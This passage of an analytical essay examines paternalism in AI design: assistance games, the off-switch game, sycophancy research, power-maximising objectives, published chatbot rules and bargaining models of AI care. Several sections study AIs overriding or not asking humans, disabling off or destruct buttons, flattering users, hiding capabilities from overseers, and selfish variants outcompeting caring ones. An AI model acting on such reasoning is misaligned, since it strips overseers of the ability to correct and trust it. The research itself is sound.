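Carroll and colleagues therefore propose that an approach is acceptable only if every self the AI could bring about rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Helping Nadia quit fails this test because the contented smoker would rather the AI did nothing, and soothing her fails because the Nadia who wants to quit would too. Arranging health checks passes. If health checks weren't available, the AI could only do nothing, since no mixture of helping and soothing would satisfy both selves.

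This rule compares each self's ratings only with that same self's rating of doing nothing. Unlike adding up the ratings, it doesn't require assuming that a 9 from one self means more than a 7 from the other. But it also lets a contented smoker veto the help Nadia asked for, even though that self doesn't exist and only the AI could create it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too restrictive. They compare eight objectives and conclude that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

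Kanwal and Tran agree that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. They would limit influence rather than try to avoid it. They compare how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed under some baseline, and limit both the total difference and the speed of change. They also require that the person isn't too dissatisfied with the final result. Soothing Nadia would pass this last test, because she would end up a contented smoker, but a strict enough speed limit would rule it out. Helping her quit could meet both requirements.

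Combining the tests improves on using final approval alone, but Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline open. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may preserve the harm. The goal they give the AI within these limits is also partly paternalistic, since it combines preference satisfaction with objective aspects of human flourishing.

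Keeping preferences fixed isn't neutral either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a personalised assistant which aims at a user's current preferences fails to account for later changes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in someone's moral preferences but may need to ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused the change. This seems right, and it means that neither earlier nor later preferences should always take priority. The AI should follow Nadia's new view if she stopped wanting to quit after reading good evidence that the harm was small, but not if she stopped because the AI had soothed her to get better ratings.

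### Flattery

Sycophantic chatbots, which agree too readily with their users, provide evidence of what happens when an AI serves people's approval instead of their valuations. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of these cases.

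They then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one that didn't flatter. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some of these people may have been right to feel surer of themselves. But the higher ratings aren't evidence that the flattering chatbot gave better advice.

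People also choose flattery after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% picked the flattering AI. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

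More flattery doesn't always bring more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering, and with no such instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and satisfying than the others. But they didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a good deal. Naveed and Fain also found no significant differences in how often people changed their opinions or in how good their final emails were.

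Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people who described what they wanted from AI mentioned truthfulness more than any other value. People's approval of flattery therefore conflicts with what they say they want. But that approval may not be simply a mistake, because people can reasonably want respect as well as accuracy, and an assistant could disagree with them more kindly. The evidence is a reason for designers to measure accuracy separately from satisfaction, but not to ignore how users want an assistant to treat them.

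Approval after the fact is a better guide when people have had time to see the consequences, but it still misses some mistakes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs or in which users handed over value judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

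In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these harms got more approval than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But ratings were above average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory hasn't noticed the mistake, so they can't mark the AI down for it.

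These data don't show how the same users would have rated a better response, and Sharma and colleagues note that some people may genuinely want to defer to an AI. Training also doesn't necessarily reproduce the bias in the ratings. The researchers tested a model that scores responses for use in training, and choosing the responses it scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

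### Reasons, preferences and flourishing

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI researchers are wrong to treat preferences as basic. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking leaves the reasons out. If Nadia wants to quit smoking to save money, finding her a cheaper brand would help somewhat, but it wouldn't help if she wants to live to see her grandchildren grow up. Her ranking of smoking and not smoking could be the same in both cases, so an AI that knows only the ranking can't tell what she would think of a new option. People may also have no ranking between some options, such as a poor life in a democracy and a secure life without political freedom.

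Edelman and colleagues develop this criticism. Someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and their choices look the same either way. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick" models of value, which represent what people care about and why, and distinguish lasting values from addictions and passing fads. When a user asks about health, such a system might infer that the user means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

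The critics are at least right that the practice is common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The papers date from 2016 to 2024 and all cite at least one of four influential papers on training methods, so they represent the mainstream of that period better than the whole field.

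Defenders of preferences have a good answer to part of this. According to Wright, the computer scientist Stuart Russell understands human objectives as preferences over complete future lives. Nadia can rank a life without cigarettes above a life with them even though she smokes on most evenings, so her addiction is a reason not to infer her preferences from her purchases, but it isn't a reason to stop using her preferences. Russell's machine would also be uncertain about those preferences, which would give it a reason to ask her. Knowing her reasons would help it predict her ranking, but it would still act on the ranking. This reply is less convincing when people have no complete ranking of future lives.

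Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI should follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in these norms should negotiate them. Norms can protect people's choices, as the requirement of informed consent does in medicine. But other people could also agree that assistants must never buy cigarettes for anyone, and their agreement wouldn't make the norm reflect Nadia's own valuation.

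Others want AI to aim directly at people's wellbeing. Gabriel sees two advantages: such an AI wouldn't help people harm themselves, and people disagree less about the main parts of a good life than about what it is rational to want. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that avoiding harm isn't enough and that AI systems should actively support human flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships.

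Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that this could easily become paternalism, especially if a system has hidden views about how to live and pushes people towards them. They answer that users must keep the power to decide what the system aims at. Some people may want a system that just follows instructions, while others may authorise it to hold them to their long-term goals. They call the latter "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. This condition makes the proposal closer to non-paternalistic altruism than its name suggests. The AI promotes flourishing because the person has asked it to, whereas an AI that did so without being asked would be following J.

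Even if Nadia authorises the arrangement on Monday, the AI has to decide what to do when she tries to cancel it on Thursday. One solution is to let her cancel at any time, with the cancellation taking effect a week later. In the earlier example, she ordered cigarettes because the pleasure was immediate and the harm wasn't. If cancelling can only get her cigarettes next week, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, and she compares 2 with 6, as she did on Monday. She would then cancel only if she had changed her mind about smoking, and the AI wouldn't need its own view about whether she should smoke.

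## Which proposed AI designs have this structure?

The best-known design with this structure is the assistance game, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. In the formula (1 − α)G + αu, α = 1, so G drops out and the machine has no goal of its own. Because it is uncertain about u, it maximises the expected value of u given what it has learned.

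### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game between a human and a robot with these parts:

- the possible states of the world, and the actions each player can take
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward function, which gives both players the same reward at each step and depends on a parameter θ describing what the human wants
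- a starting distribution over θ, which both players know, although only the human knows the true value
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count

A robot can share a human's reward without sharing the human's tastes. If the human wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want the human to have coffee rather than want it for itself.

Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the game, later summarised the approach in three principles, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The first principle is pure non-paternalistic altruism. The third does not specify which behaviour counts as evidence, and none of the three rules out the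 machine changing the preferences it is meant to satisfy.

The game gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the original examples, the human makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips. Suppose the robot assumes that she makes whatever she values most. If she makes two paperclips, it infers that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1 and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, it infers that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.04 on her own two items but gains her 3.2 on the robot's.

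For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved one with more than 10^400. The assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the blueprint. Both gain a point for each correct action and lose one for each wrong action. An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm did almost nothing, because it learned that building usually lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained their assistant to predict the house and the person's next action, then plan using those predictions.

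With simulated builders, this assistant did about 26% of the building and cut the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert did about 3%. Real participants rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed similar ones.

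Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own correct actions. They warn that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. This is a warm-glow reward, because it depends on who builds the house and not only on whether the person gets it.

Language models can use the same framework to decide when to ask a question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a model lists several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks it only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble to the user. On a set of household tasks, this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask for clarification satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could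 easily correct a wrong answer, the method often answered without asking. Other language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

### The value of asking

Suppose a machine can take an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 if it acts and 0 if it does nothing. If the human knows which case it is and the machine asks her first, she approves the action only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

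In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They treat a human's "no" as switching the machine off. If she always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting immediately or doing nothing, and it is strictly better when the machine is unsure whether the action would be good or bad for her. The machine doesn't resist being switched off, because her decision to do so is evidence that the action would have been bad for her.

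Now suppose the human misjudges with probability e, approving bad actions and rejecting good ones equally often. Asking yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is less than 2 once e exceeds 0.4. At that point the machine does better, by the human's own utility, if it acts without asking.

The threshold falls as the machine becomes more confident. If the action has a probability p of being good, with p above one half, acting yields 20p − 10 and asking yields 10p − 10e. The machine therefore acts without asking once e exceeds 1 − p.

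| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a human who never errs | Error rate above which the machine overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

The machine's own best guess has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so the machine overrides the human whenever it estimates that she is more likely to be wrong than it is.

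A non-paternalistic aim can therefore produce paternalistic conduct. The machine maximises u throughout and never uses J, the carer's own ranking on the person's behalf. But someone whose machine goes ahead without consulting her would have trouble telling it from one that follows J. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Few people would object to that, but a sufficiently capable machine might treat adults the same way.

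A constant error rate is probably too pessimistic about adults, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this too. If the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from asking = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of correction

Responsiveness is how much the human's chance of approving the action rises, on average, as the action gets slightly better for her. A correction is any decision that goes against the machine's best guess. Someone who presses the switch at random has a responsiveness of zero, so asking her can only do harm. The gain from asking is largest when the machine is very uncertain and the human's decisions closely track her interests.

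Even if the human never errs, an AI may have reason not to ask her. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. Rob should therefore book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that he will mishear yes as no, or no as yes. Neth also points out that the argument for asking assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it.

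The human may also lack information the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this can give a machine a reason to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. The problem disappears if the human can see everything the machine sees, which is an argument for making machines explain what they know before they ask a human for a decision.

### Replies to the override problem

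One reply is that overriding people is sometimes right. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot that always obeys gives up the chance to do better than the human would, but the benefits of disobedience depend on the robot having an accurate model of the human. A robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less than it should, whereas one whose model includes irrelevant things obeys more. Designers who want robots to err towards obedience should therefore give them richer models of what people might want.

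Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that giving a machine more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes it easier to correct but less useful.

An apparent human error may also be the machine's failure to understand. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. Suppose the person wants shape A, which requires her next block to go at the side. For shape B, she could put it at the side or on top. A robot that assumes she is building as if alone treats a block at the side as twice as likely under A as under B. If the robot starts 30% confident in A, a block at the side raises its confidence to only 46%, so it carries on building B. A block on top would make it surer of B, so neither move will stop it. This happens whenever the robot starts less than one-third confident in A.

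Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects people to choose actions partly to inform it. It takes a block placed at the side as a sign that the person wants A, because someone who wanted B could have put the block on top. They prove that, in one class of games, the robot learns the person's goal in a single step. Some researchers worry that people don't always act so helpfully. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot will still be more responsive to what people do, and so easier to steer. They have tested the method only on simple block-building.

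A non-paternalist can also point out that people care about who makes their decisions. If the person in our calculation dislikes being overruled as much as losing 3 units, acting without asking yields 2 − 3 = −1, and the machine overrides her only when e exceeds 0.7. A large enough benefit would still outweigh the dislike, as in Wright's example of the patient who refuses treatment.

Designers who want a firmer guarantee can give the machine a separate reason to defer. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with a small set of utilities that includes keeping the off switch working. In our example, a bonus of more than 1 for asking would make the machine ask even a human who was right only half the time. But if the stakes were ten times as large, the same bonus would have little effect. The "non-Archimedean" utilities in the title of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty,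 Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* avoid this weakness because they let some considerations outweigh any amount of others.

A machine built this way is no longer a pure altruist, because it has its own goal, G, of remaining under human control. It will sometimes let people make mistakes that a machine that perfectly served u would prevent. This seems acceptable while nobody can check the machine's estimates of p and e, since an overconfident machine would overestimate p and could easily mistake disagreement for human error.

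### Adding up other people's rewards

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes an AI that is motivated by kindness, which he defines as maximising the rewards of everyone it knows about. Its objective is

Σⱼ E[Rⱼ(now) + γRⱼ(next step) + γ²Rⱼ(the step after) + …]

where Rⱼ is person j's own reward function and γ is a discount factor. As in an assistance game, the AI has no separate goal. With several people, the sum also depends on how we compare one person's units of reward with another's, a difficulty that assistance games share when they serve several principals.

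The aim is non-paternalistic, but the method of estimating Rⱼ may not be. Hewson assumes that other people's reward functions resemble the AI's own. In a conversation, the AI would swap the name labels on the messages to put itself in the other person's position, predict how they would respond, and learn from the reward it estimated they would get. Like the carers in the Cologne experiment, it could judge others by its own tastes even while trying to maximise their reward. For example, it could buy mostly vegetables for someone who wanted few.

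Hewson acknowledges that the proposal has no experimental support and that it doesn't explain how to infer other people's reward functions. The second gap is serious because the AI's estimate of Rⱼ determines whether it serves people's valuations or its own. Assistance games at least treat that estimate as uncertain and give the AI a reason to improve it.

### Maximising people's power

Another option is not to estimate u at all. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that increases people's ability to reach many different goals, whatever their actual goals are. In the version that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive from a list of axioms, a person's power is

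I = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, discounted for delay, and the sum covers all their possible goals. Someone who can choose with certainty between four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, is worth log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

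In a small simulation, a locked door separated a person from the place they wanted to reach. A robot was there too, but it didn't know which place that was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This objective fails our tests for respecting people's valuations. Suppose the AI can stock a kitchen with either tea alone or coffee and water, and the person likes tea best. One drink gives them 0 bits and two give them 1 bit, so the AI prefers coffee and water. It would have this preference whatever the person liked, which makes it a paternalist by Dziewulski and Woźny's definition. The AI doesn't favor any particular goals for people, but it favors giving them options whether or not they value having them.

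The AI is more accommodating in practice than its objective suggests. Heitzig and Potham show that it has reason to commit itself to following orders, because people can achieve more goals when it does what they say. A tea drinker who could order the shopping would therefore get tea. The AI also allows for human error. In one example, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks them to confirm an order once and then obeys. And it limits the number of options it offers, because too many would lead people to choose badly.

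Heitzig and Potham also list several worrying possibilities. The AI would probably disable a button that destroyed it, since pressing it would permanently deprive people of the AI's help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but not if it expected people to use the button too often or thought its help too valuable to interrupt. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate, and it might gain more power for itself than it gave to them. It would provide the means of self-harm only if it expected the person not to use them that way. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that all these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power, but they call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach. They also have the AI favour actions that increase power but not always choose the highest-scoring one, in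 case the formula misses something important.

They suggest a compromise with assistance games in which the AI weights each goal by the probability that the person has it. If the AI thinks the person wants tea with probability 0.9, and coffee or water with probability 0.05 each, the sum inside the logarithm is 0.9 for tea and 0.1 for the other two drinks together, so it stocks tea. The AI keeps people's options open while it knows little about their goals, which is sensible when a wrong guess about u would be hard to reverse. Its behavior approaches ordinary assistance as it learns more.

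### Maternal instincts

In August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts. His reason was that a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He also argued that a superintelligent AI with such instincts wouldn't want to remove them, because it wouldn't want people to die.

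This proposal is mainly about how strong and stable the AI's care is, which in our terms means a high α that the AI doesn't want to lower. The comparison with a mother and baby points towards paternalism about whose valuations should count. A baby's crying changes what its mother does, but she decides what it needs, and she won't let it play with a knife just because it wants to. An AI with a high α and its own ranking J could similarly care a great deal about people while controlling how they live.

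An assistance-game machine would treat a baby much the same way, because a baby's error rate is very high. The two designs differ more over adults, because the assistance-game machine defers once it believes that a person can judge their own interests, whereas a purely maternal one might not. Good parents let grown children make their own decisions, so a fuller version of Hinton's idea could include this deference. But something other than the maternal instinct would then have to determine when people count as grown up.

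### The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Anthropic and OpenAI train their chatbots to follow published documents that describe how the chatbots should behave. Developers don't currently give their chatbots an explicit formula for human utility, but we can still ask which of the rules in these documents a non-paternalistic altruist would accept.

Much of the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is non-paternalistic. Claude should look for the goals behind a request and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can say so but should still fix it the user's way. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking about it, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

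Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing and to encourage only reliance that they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it, and so may endorse relying on Claude for it. This standard is non-paternalistic if the reflection is the user's own, although Claude usually has to guess what the user would conclude.

Other parts rely on a standard that doesn't come from the individual user. To judge what is good for someone, Claude should draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom, by which flattery, isolation and support for unhealthy habits count as harmful, and moralising counts as disrespectful. Most users would probably agree, but for someone who had thought carefully and preferred isolation, this standard would be a form of J. Weighing welfare separately from autonomy also makes Claude resemble Pollak's parent,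 who cares about what the child wants but puts extra weight on the child eating vegetables.

Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, even if Claude's own ethical reasoning seems to favour doing so, because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. Like the bonus for asking, this is a separate reason to defer, and it doesn't rely on the kind of calculation in the off-switch game. It protects people's ability to correct AI systems, which is different from a user's authority over their own life.

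The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar mixture. If a conversation seems to go against a user's broader long-term goals, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect the user's decision. It shouldn't flatter users or steer them towards an agenda of its own. These rules fit non-paternalistic altruism well, since the assistant corrects possible mistakes and leaves the choice to the user. Under either document, an AI would probably give an adult smoker like Nadia a short warning and then get her the cigarettes.

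The Model Spec is more protective about self-harm and emotional reliance. The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm, and it should avoid fostering emotional reliance on itself, even in users who see it as a companion. The Model Spec is most protective of teenagers, putting their safety first even when it conflicts with other aims such as intellectual freedom. A non-paternalist could defend that priority by arguing that teenagers misjudge their own interests more often than adults do, which is a claim about e. But the rule also covers teenagers with good judgement, and for them it works as an extra weight on safety.

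## How much, and how exactly, must an AI care?

The machine in an assistance game has an altruism weight of α = 1 by design. An AI that picks up its motives during training might have goals of its own and only some concern for people. We then need to know how far α can fall below 1 before people end up worse off than they were without AI. In Mohseni's bargaining model, the required α can be modest or very close to 1, depending mainly on how much more an AI values resources as it becomes more capable.

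### The model

Humanity and the AI population divide one unit of resources. If people get a share y, their payoff is

u(y) = 1 − e^(−sy)

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had the whole unit and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. This is the baseline, b. AI raises s, which lets people reach the same payoff with a smaller share, x = 1/s. At s = 10 they need only a tenth of the resources.

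The AI keeps the rest and turns each unit into κ units of output towards its own goal, so κ measures its capability. If people get too little to maintain the labour and infrastructure the AI relies on, its output falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be. At θ = 0 the AI produces nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them. The AI's payoff is the weighted average (1 − α)G + αu, where G is its goal output.

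Mohseni calls the relationship mutualistic if people get more than b and the AI gets more than it would with all the resources and no people. This is a weak condition, since people can get more than b even when the AI takes almost all the gains from cooperation. Mohseni uses it to test the common hope that people and AI will keep needing each other and that people will therefore be better off than before.

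### Exchange without care

An AI with α = 0 pays people only for what they contribute, which is a fraction 1 − θ of its output. People can therefore stay above their baseline only if x is less than 1 − θ. At s = 10, they can't stay above it once θ reaches 0.9. Capability, κ, doesn't change this, because it multiplies the AI's output both with and without human help.

Even an AI that needs people may give them less than x. Suppose people can keep everything running on 5% of the resources. An AI with all the bargaining power will offer exactly 5%, for a payoff of about 0.39, unless people would get more by refusing. Refusing may not help them, because a breakdown could leave them with less than they had before AI, for example if AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

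People may also be able to damage the AI, which gives them some extra leverage. This leverage depends on the damage as a fraction of the AI's output, so the same threat weakens as κ grows. Leverage also belongs only to those who supply something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of people control what the AI depends on, and they stay above their baseline without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 even at θ = 0.5. The gap comes from an assumption that the majority have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

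Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, θ might never reach 1.

### Replacing leverage with care

At θ = 1, everything the AI leaves to people costs it goal output, and only care can make that worthwhile. Leaving people the share x costs κx units of goal output and raises the human payoff from 0 to b. The AI gains from this only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κx, which gives a lower bound:

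α ≥ κx/(κx + b)

Offering people more than x wouldn't relax this condition, because each additional unit adds less to their payoff. The bound holds no matter how the two sides bargain.

An AI with all the bargaining power has to care more than this, because it picks the share it likes best. To such an AI, an extra unit is worth αu′(y) in human hands, where u′ is the rate at which the human payoff rises, and (1 − α)κ in its own. People get at least x if the AI is still willing to give at that point, which requires

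α ≥ κ/(κ + u′(x))

At s = 10, u′(x) is 10/e, or about 3.68.

| Capability κ | Lower bound on α | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

An AI with κ = 10 and α = 0.65 falls between the two thresholds. It would rather leave people a tenth of the resources than have no people, but it would prefer to leave them only about 6%, for a payoff of 0.46. With an α of 0.5 or less, it would leave them nothing, because it values keeping even the first unit at least as much as giving it away. In the logarithmic example with 100 units, by contrast, an altruist with any positive α gave something to a person who had nothing.

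The requirement grows quickly, though this is hard to see from values of α near 1. An AI with all the bargaining power must weight the human payoff 2.7 times as heavily as its own goal at κ = 10, and 272 times as heavily at κ = 1,000.

### The premise of an insatiable goal

Since x = 1/s, both thresholds depend only on the ratio of κ to s. If AI raises human productivity as fast as its own capability grows, the thresholds for a system that starts at κ = 10 and s = 10 stay at 0.61 and 0.73. People need an ever smaller share, and providing it always reduces the AI's goal output by the same amount. Mohseni accepts this but argues that there is a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy people need. If s stopped at 100 while κ rose to 10,000, the thresholds would return to 0.994 and 0.996.

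The claim that people will need a nearly perfect altruist therefore depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as κ grows, the value of another unit of resources to the AI grows without limit relative to its value to people who have just the share they need. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, both with and without goal output that grew with capability. When output grew with capability, 42% of the combinations required an α of at least 0.9, compared with none when it didn't. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

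Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend part of this premise in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a single unlimited preference makes an AI's preferences as a whole unlimited, just as a person who wants only so much oxygen can always use more resources if they also want to improve the world. Even an AI whose only preference was for one car to be red could use more resources to check the colour and guard the car.

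This argument shows at most that an AI would always have some use for more resources. Mohseni's premise also requires the value of those resources to keep rising with κ. Suppose an AI values the logarithm of its goal output, ln κ + ln(1 − y). It always wants more, but κ doesn't affect how much it values an extra unit of resources. At s = 10 it needs an α of only about 0.23, whatever its capability and even if it has all the bargaining power. How quickly an AI's returns diminish therefore matters more than whether it could ever be fully satisfied.

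Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) notes that some of the preferences AIs acquire by accident may take little to satisfy. It recommends that developers consider satisfying them, because refusing could needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an adversary. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, though, the same AI would probably also have a preference that takes a lot to satisfy.

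### Care for a proxy

Training may teach an AI to care about something that only partly tracks the human payoff. Mohseni represents such a proxy as ψu + (1 − ψ)h, where ψ is its fidelity, from 0 to 1, and h is a constant. The AI then bargains as if it cared about people's actual payoff with an altruism weight of

αψ/(1 − α + αψ)

A fidelity of one half doubles the required ratio of α to 1 − α. At κ = 10 and full bargaining power, this raises the required α from 0.73 to 0.84.

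A constant error is easy to correct because the AI can't increase h. More care then makes up for the inaccuracy of any proxy with a fidelity above zero. If the AI can raise the proxy by flattering people or lowering their expectations, more care isn't enough, and the AI needs a better target first.

### Several AIs

When several AIs care about people, each would rather that another AI provided for them. Suppose two AIs with κ = 10 each control half of the resources, with s still at 10. One has an α of 0.9 and wants people to have about 22%. The other has an α of 0.7, slightly below the threshold of 0.73, and wants them to have about 8.5%. The first AI gives 22%, and the second gives nothing because people already have more than it wants for them.

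Mohseni assumes that AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, so the less caring AI comes to control almost everything. People's share falls to 8.5%, below the 10% they need. In this model, one highly caring AI can't protect people for long unless the others also care enough or something limits their growth.

Selection works in a similar way on variants of a single AI. A variant that leaves people a tenth of the resources grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. Mohseni shows that the selfish variant spreads unless its expected loss from sanctions is at least as large as the share the caring variant gives away. A 30% chance of losing half its resources would be enough here, since the expected loss is 15% and the caring variant gives away 10%. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection gets worse as selfish variants spread. In this example, selfish variants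 take over once they make up more than a third of the population.

Mohseni finds that care survives competition only while somebody penalises its absence. The penalty can be any loss, including a developer retiring a model or customers leaving it. Developers currently decide which models to copy, so they can make selection favour care.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that rewards can also sustain care. AIs that share the same software and hardware may all fail at once, and people may choose to restore those that have helped them. Helping people therefore acts as insurance, though it slows an AI's growth in normal times. For this to work, the AIs must be unable to recover by themselves, and people must be able to tell which ones have helped. Checking this takes effort and benefits everyone, so people may leave it to others. Even when selection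 favours some help, the amount may be too small for humanity to survive. The two models rely on different mechanisms, but in both, competition preserves care only while people can affect how AIs grow.

### Getting through the transition

Partial care can also make the move to independent AI harder. In another of Mohseni's models, people can halt development while AI still needs them, or continue and bargain later with a stronger AI. They sometimes halt even when some division would leave both sides better off, because the AI can't credibly promise it. In an example where κ rises from 2 to 100, this happens in 65% of the possible later situations at α = 0, in 86% at α = 0.8, in 43% at α = 0.99 and in none at α = 0.998 or above. At α = 0.8 the AI gives people everything while κ is 2, so they have more to lose by continuing.

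People would also need to know how capable the AI is. If they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, then a caring AI and a selfish one both have a reason to hide their abilities. Mohseni proves that both kinds do so when they lose little enough by hiding and highly capable AIs are not too common. An AI that hides its abilities could therefore still have a high α.

### Little reason to harm people

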